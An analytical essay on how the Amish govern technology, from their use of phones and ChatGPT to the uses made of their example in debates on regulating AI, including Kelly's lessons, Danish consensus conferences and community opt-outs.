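People mostly used AI for routine work such as writing emails, drafting contracts and making spreadsheets, Harrison Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, citing German's article. Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication firm employs about 30 people and takes on government work, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. Nobody German interviewed used a smartphone, and they went online almost entirely at work. John Wengerd, 19, said he could not lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, so it was out of reach when he was "vulnerable". The older rules about where a device belongs already limited his use of AI.

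Those rules do not stop members from reaching a chatbot through an ordinary phone call, however. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes how Lewis Wengerd, 21, had to research an excavating machine for his employer and had no computer to hand. His church had kept the internet off his flip phone, but he used the phone to call 1-800-CHATGPT, a number that connects callers to the chatbot's voice. Presumably anyone with a black-box phone or a key to a phone shanty could do the same. To prevent this, a church would need a rule about whom or what members may talk to, because removing more features from the phone would not help.

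Few Amish people use AI so far. Smith (2026), in *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country, women urge leaders*, puts the Amish population in and around Holmes and Wayne counties at nearly 40,000. Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10 per cent of those have tried generative AI. Applied to that population, his estimates imply that fewer than 2,000 people, or less than 5 per cent, have tried it. These are one man's estimates, and according to Amish America, they may not fully count teenagers, some of whom have easier access to smartphones than adults do. An Amish reader who commented on the site had never heard of the telephone number.

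### The charge of hypocrisy

German's article provoked a blog post, Ethics Alarms' *Amish Integrity?* (2026), which calls the Amish "a cult without integrity regarding technology". It argues that nobody can take seriously a sect that embraces AI while rejecting mains electricity, television and cars. The post wrongly assumes that the Amish think modern technology is corrupting in itself. Their rules can be odd or out of date without being hypocritical. One reader of the blog replied similarly that a hypocrite preaches one thing and does the opposite, while burdensome and seemingly irrational rules can show commitment to a group.

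Some of the people Ems met come closer to that reader's definition of a hypocrite. She repeatedly spoke with members who owned a mobile phone despite their church's rule against it. Noah, the minister, had a smartphone and a Facebook account. He told her that how a person uses a technology matters more than whether he uses it. He tried to live by "conviction, confession and contrition", which meant setting a good example, asking others to hold him to account and admitting his mistakes.

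Ems denies that such people are exploiting loopholes. She says that members are free to choose tools that suit their work and values, that they do so through long conversations with their families and churches, and that these conversations never enter the Ordnung.

In *Tech-savvy Amish*, a review of Ems's book, the religious historian David Weaver-Zercher (2022) describes an "Unspoken Deal" in which ministers preach against phones and computers but seldom stop business owners from using them, and the owners keep their use discreet. Ems regards this discretion as respect for shared values. Weaver-Zercher is not fully persuaded, and says this is a little like hearing that his son respects his values because the boy breaks the rules only when his father isn't looking.

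Ems has a good answer for cases where other members know what is going on and can object, as the bishop did at Noah's company. But the church can't discuss a phone that nobody knows about, so it can't accept or refuse it. In the conference paper, Ems concedes that some people may keep computers out of sight because they are afraid of being caught with one.

### How far the forecast held

Rheingold's forecast seems to have held up for formal rules in Lancaster, though the evidence is thin. The main evidence is that the Amish man knew of no district that allowed mobile phones, and that Hoover said in 2026 that the Lancaster Amish had "found loopholes" for having mobile phones and smartphones, which implies that their churches didn't permit them. Some churches elsewhere, including the Wengerds' church in Ohio, have approved simpler phones. The forecast was a much less useful guide to what people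 would do, as the merchant's sales figures had already suggested.

The distinction between business and personal use has also become harder to maintain. A workshop telephone counts as a business telephone because it stays in the workshop, but a mobile phone goes home with its owner, and the church cannot tell business calls from personal ones.

Mobile phones were also harder to ban because many Amish firms already relied on them while their churches were still arguing about them. Churches had banned the car before members came to depend on it, but a ban on mobile phones meant asking people to risk their income. The districts that did get members to give up their phones offered a substitute that was too big to hide. This suggests that Amish churches can still reverse a widespread habit if they can see it and can meet the need behind it. Neither condition holds for a smartphone that a member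 keeps secret and uses for entertainment.

Scholars disagree about how serious this is. In 2017 the psychologist Charles Jantzi asked whether social media might be a "fatal error" for the Amish and leaned towards thinking so. Weaver-Zercher expects them to come to terms with smartphones, with the strictest groups refusing them and the rest using them somewhat less than their neighbours do. The Amish population has kept growing since 2017, so phones have not caused a mass departure from the churches, but population figures don't measure whether people visit each other less.

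Hoover, who knows the Lancaster Amish as a neighbour and supplier, thinks their leaders are now deciding how to handle smartphones. He is "pretty sure there is going to be a big split".

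## The Amish example in debates on governing technology

Readers outside Lancaster County have mostly read Rheingold's article for its advice about discussing technology and paid little attention to its forecast. Few of them cite it directly. Many more writers took the Amish example from elsewhere, often from the editor who had commissioned the article.

### Who cites the article

In August 1999 Stephanie Stauffer forwarded the full text of Rheingold's article, without comment, to Humanist, an email discussion group for scholars who use computers in the humanities. *The Amish and Cell Phones* (2007), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, links to the article and argues that the real issue is wider than mobile phones, because individuals can now use many technologies without their community's permission. This extends Umble's point about the missing wire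 to other devices.

The most recent direct use comes from Mennonites. In *Five things Friday roundup*, an August 2026 article for Anabaptist World, Garber and Garber recall a 1999 piece by "a tech writer" who visited the Amish, and they repeat its closing question about putting community first without giving Rheingold's name or the title. Josh Garber had served on the committee that wrote an AI policy for the Mennonite Central Committee, a relief organisation. The policy allows new uses of AI if they fit the organisation's values, and discussion of it continues. This approach is close to what Rheingold recommended, though the organisation had a religious tradition to start from.

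Few academic works seem to cite "Look Who's Talking". Even *Leavers and Takers* (Demmers and O'Neil, 2001), which asks how traditional communities might join the internet on their own terms, never mentions the Amish, and the only work by Rheingold it cites is *The Virtual Community*. The article also seems to appear rarely in research on technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely social effects.

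Writers have also drawn the Amish example from other sources. *The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from David Friedman's book on unusual legal systems, and UnHerd relies on Wetmore's interview with Quartz. Newport, in *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, takes the example from Kevin Kelly, who had sent Rheingold to Lancaster while editing *Wired*.

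Kelly later visited the Amish himself. In *Amish Hackers* (2009), a post on his blog The Technium, he credits Rheingold as the source of an Amish man's remark that the Amish want to slow progress down, not stop it. When Kelly reused the passage in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010), he attributed the remark only to "one Amish man". Readers who know the Amish example through the book may therefore never have heard of Rheingold.

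The details have also changed in retelling. Kelly passes on an anecdote in which bishops let two ministers, both contractors, keep mobile phones in their hired drivers' vans. The internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who cites Kelly in Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), says the phones were in buggies.

### Kelly's lessons

Kelly draws four lessons from the Amish. They are willing to refuse things, they judge by experience rather than theory, they have criteria, and they choose as a group. He uses credit cards to illustrate judging by experience. A few Amish people got them, presumably for business, and some farmers ran up debts that their relatives had to help repay. After this trial, the elders ruled against the cards.

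Kelly contrasts this method with the precautionary principle, which, as he puts it, forbids a new technology until someone proves it harmless. He says the Amish let enthusiasts try a technology until it proves harmful. This fairly describes how the Amish handled credit cards and workshop telephones, but not cars or public electricity, which churches banned with very little experience of either. Kelly also says the Amish start by refusing anything new, which is hard to reconcile with his account of eager experimenters.

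Rheingold thought his readers lacked discussion about technology, but Kelly thinks they lack the ability to give it up together. "We are good at trying first, not good at relinquishing," he writes, and he had seen no group other than the Amish do this. He looked for large-scale bans on technologies over the past 1,000 years and found about 40. Most did not last much longer than the technology would have taken to become obsolete, and his chart shows that bans have become shorter over the centuries.

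The chart is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kelly plotted only bans that had ended. A ban imposed in 1950 could appear only if it had lasted less than about 60 years, so recent bans would look short even if societies had not become worse at keeping them. The chart also excludes the Amish ban on owning cars, which is about a century old, because that ban is still in force.

Kelly reaches a very different conclusion from Rheingold. He wants individuals to use as little technology as suits them, while the world produces as much as possible so that everyone has more to choose from. He points out that the Amish rely on this abundance, since they do not refine their own kerosene, make their own solar panels or train their own doctors. His advice would help individuals choose carefully, but it leaves little for a community to decide. He makes an exception for things that close off other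 people's options, such as lethal weapons. People will disagree about which technologies belong in that category, and they could hardly settle it without the kind of public discussion that Rheingold wanted.

### Citizens' panels

Richard Sclove, who directed the Loka Institute in Massachusetts, had drawn a political lesson from the Amish before Rheingold visited them. His book *Democracy and Technology* (1995) argues that a society's tools affect how democratic it is, and that its degree of democracy affects which tools it develops. Westhues (1996), in *Review of Richard E. Sclove, Democracy and Technology*, reports that the Old Order Amish are his first example. According to Elon University's summary of his argument, Sclove wanted procedures through which citizens could evaluate new technologies and, where necessary, regulate them.

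One such procedure, the consensus conference, already existed in Denmark. It is a form of participatory technology assessment, in which ordinary citizens deliberate alongside or in place of experts. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, explains that the Danish Board of Technology developed it in the late 1980s from an American format for assessing medical technologies. The American version relied on experts, but the Danish one gave lay people the central role.

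The organisers choose between 10 and 25 citizens by lot, adjusting the draw so that the panel has, for example, equal numbers of men and women. Over two weekends the citizens study the subject, write the questions they want answered and pick speakers from a list of experts and interest groups. For the first two days of the four-day conference that follows, the speakers answer questions in public, and the panel sometimes withdraws to work out what it still doesn't understand. The citizens spend the last two days writing a report, which they present to decision-makers in front of an audience. They do not settle its contents by majority vote or negotiation, according to *The Danish Consensus Conference*.

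Sclove told Democracy Now! in 1996 that the Danes had held 12 of these conferences and that several had led to changes in the law. He said they led Parliament to go slow on animal biotechnology, restrict genetic screening in hiring and insurance, and ban the irradiation of food other than dry spices. Sclove advocated such panels, and Parliament may have had other reasons too. But the panels had at least discussed these particular technologies in public before Parliament made decisions about them.

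Rheingold wrote that the "English" had little discussion of this sort. He was thinking of Americans, and other countries had more of it than his article suggests. In March 1999, two months after *Wired* published the article, 14 Australians including a stockbroker, a furniture maker and a tarot reader held their country's first consensus conference, on gene technology in food.

| | Amish church district | Danish consensus conference |
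|---|---|---|
| Who deliberates | Baptised members, guided by their leaders | 10 to 25 citizens chosen by lot |
| Main evidence | What members and neighbours have seen of a tool in use | Briefing papers and speakers |
| Criterion | Closeness within the church and separation from the world | None fixed in advance |
| Force of the result | Binding on members, on pain of excommunication | Advice to politicians and the public |
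| Later review | Twice a year, before communion | None built in |

The Danish procedure is fairer to people who hold unusual views, and it reaches a result within about three months. However, its panels mostly learn about a technology from speakers, while an Amish district can watch what happens to a neighbour who has bought it.

### Authority without bishops

Sclove used the Amish in an argument for democracy, while Rheingold called them authoritarian. Both descriptions have some basis, since members vote on the rules but only after vowing to obey the church. Ems warns that shunning can devastate excommunicated members. She also mentions strict gender roles, limited medicine and short schooling, and she doubts that anyone could adopt the entire Amish model elsewhere. Kelly asks where a mathematical genius would find support in such a community.

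An admirer of the Amish can reply that other societies should take technology as seriously as the Amish do without copying their form of authority. Risse (2023), in *Learning from the Amish*, argues that technology should be about as central to mainstream politics as it is to Amish affairs. Markou, in *What The Amish Can Teach Us About Technology*, uses the Amish to expose a "democratic deficit" in decisions about technology elsewhere. Neither argument depends on the authority of bishops. The Danish panels show that strangers can deliberate carefully without taking a vow, and a parliament can turn their advice into law while opponents of the law keep the right to campaign for its repeal.

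The reply works in principle, but such institutions are fragile. According to Participedia, the Danish Board of Technology organised more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, before the government dissolved it. A private foundation took over. An Amish church reviews its rules alongside communion, without government funding that could be cut.

Rheingold's comparison between the early internet and an Ordnung is also relevant to this objection, because the early users had shared norms but no bishops to enforce them, and newcomers soon overwhelmed the norms. Demmers and O'Neil describe a similar decline but emphasise that people contributed less. Programmers had once shared their work freely, but as the network grew and became more commercial, a smaller proportion of users gave anything back. In both accounts, unwritten norms worked without much authority while the group was small.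 A country is more like the later internet, and has to rely on laws that bind people who never learned the customs.

### Whose values?

An Amish district can ask whether a tool fits its way of life because its members roughly agree on what that way of life is, but Americans as a whole do not agree on theirs. Brian Boyd addresses this lack of agreement in *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024). "Amistics" is the novelist Neal Stephenson's word for a culture's choices about which technologies to make part of its life. Boyd thinks individuals are too weak to make these choices alone and humanity is too divided to make them together, so he wants families, congregations and other communities to make them.

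Boyd's best example is children's screen use. A parent can refuse to buy a phone much more easily if the child's friends don't have phones either, so a few like-minded families can help each other by refusing together. He is less convincing about larger decisions. He wants a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which no congregation can impose, and he admits that even the head of a public school district may answer to too many people to have one coherent purpose.

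The Danish panels suggest another reply, which is that people can agree on a rule without sharing the values behind it. One person might oppose genetic screening by employers to protect privacy, and another because it seems unfair to the sick. This kind of agreement works for specific questions, but it would probably not produce anything as comprehensive as an Ordnung.

### Too many tools

The historian Dixie Dillon Lane doubts that anyone can keep up with new forms of AI by judging each one separately. In Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026), a response to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on technology, she says such vigilance would be "more than a full-time job". She proposes deciding about whole categories first and considering exceptions afterwards. The Amish rejected car ownership in general, which left them free to work out when members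 might ride in one. Schools could likewise decide whether AI belongs in education at all before looking at particular products.

Lane's proposal fits the history of the car better than Kelly's rule of trying things first, but a community that decides early has to do so with little evidence. The proposal also depends on stable categories. Churches had a workable rule for telephones until telephones came with cameras and the internet. "AI" is an even looser category. Garber and Garber object to much generative AI but distinguish it from the predictive systems that help diagnose cancer. A school that followed Lane would need to say which kind of AI it meant and revisit the answer as products changed.

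### Other people's tools

A community that refuses a technology still lives among people who use it. Amish buggy drivers, for example, share the road with cars. Garber and Garber cite research finding that waste heat from data centres has warmed some Phoenix neighbourhoods by up to four degrees Fahrenheit, and residents who never use a chatbot feel that heat too. They also report that technology companies probably trained AI models on the *More-with-Less* cookbook, which Doris Janzen Longacre wrote with the Mennonite Central Committee fifty years ago.

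Refusing a technology can still protect people from many harms. A family that worries about phones interrupting dinner can keep them away from the table, whatever the neighbours do. Most of Rheingold's own examples are of this kind. Refusal does little about heat, traffic or the use of somebody's book, because other people's decisions cause the harm. To prevent such harm, a community needs laws that apply to outsiders, or at least an agreement with them.

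### Opting out of AI and governing it

Recent writers on AI use the Amish to support both kinds of response, and do not always distinguish between them. Zuckerman turned to the Amish after testing NotebookLM, a Google system that answers questions using documents its user supplies. It produced a good abstract and a ten-minute podcast from his laboratory's long paper on the size of YouTube. He worried that students who relied on it would never learn to read and combine sources themselves, and asked whether scholars and writers could have an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what they want from AI.

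Scholars could act on part of that conversation now by agreeing on what students may use. Zuckerman also hopes to slow the progress of these systems, but a university department can't make the companies that build them slow down. Ems, too, recommends a collective approach to smartphones, social media and AI without specifying who should be in the group. A family, a school or a legislature could follow her advice, and the results would be very different.

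In October 2026, Bill Gates told the *Decoder* podcast that many people might choose to live away from the technological frontier, as the Amish do, Harding reports. In the same interview he called for governments to regulate AI, arguing that companies cannot be left responsible for safety once several of them are competing. The two proposals are compatible, but regulation binds even people who disagree with it, whereas people who opt out make rules only for themselves and need the rest of society to accommodate them.

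Gates also expects humanoid robots to take over much physical work, with perhaps 20 years of disruption along the way. Amish furniture makers who sell mainly to non-Amish customers would have to compete with those robots even if their churches never allowed robots in Amish workshops.
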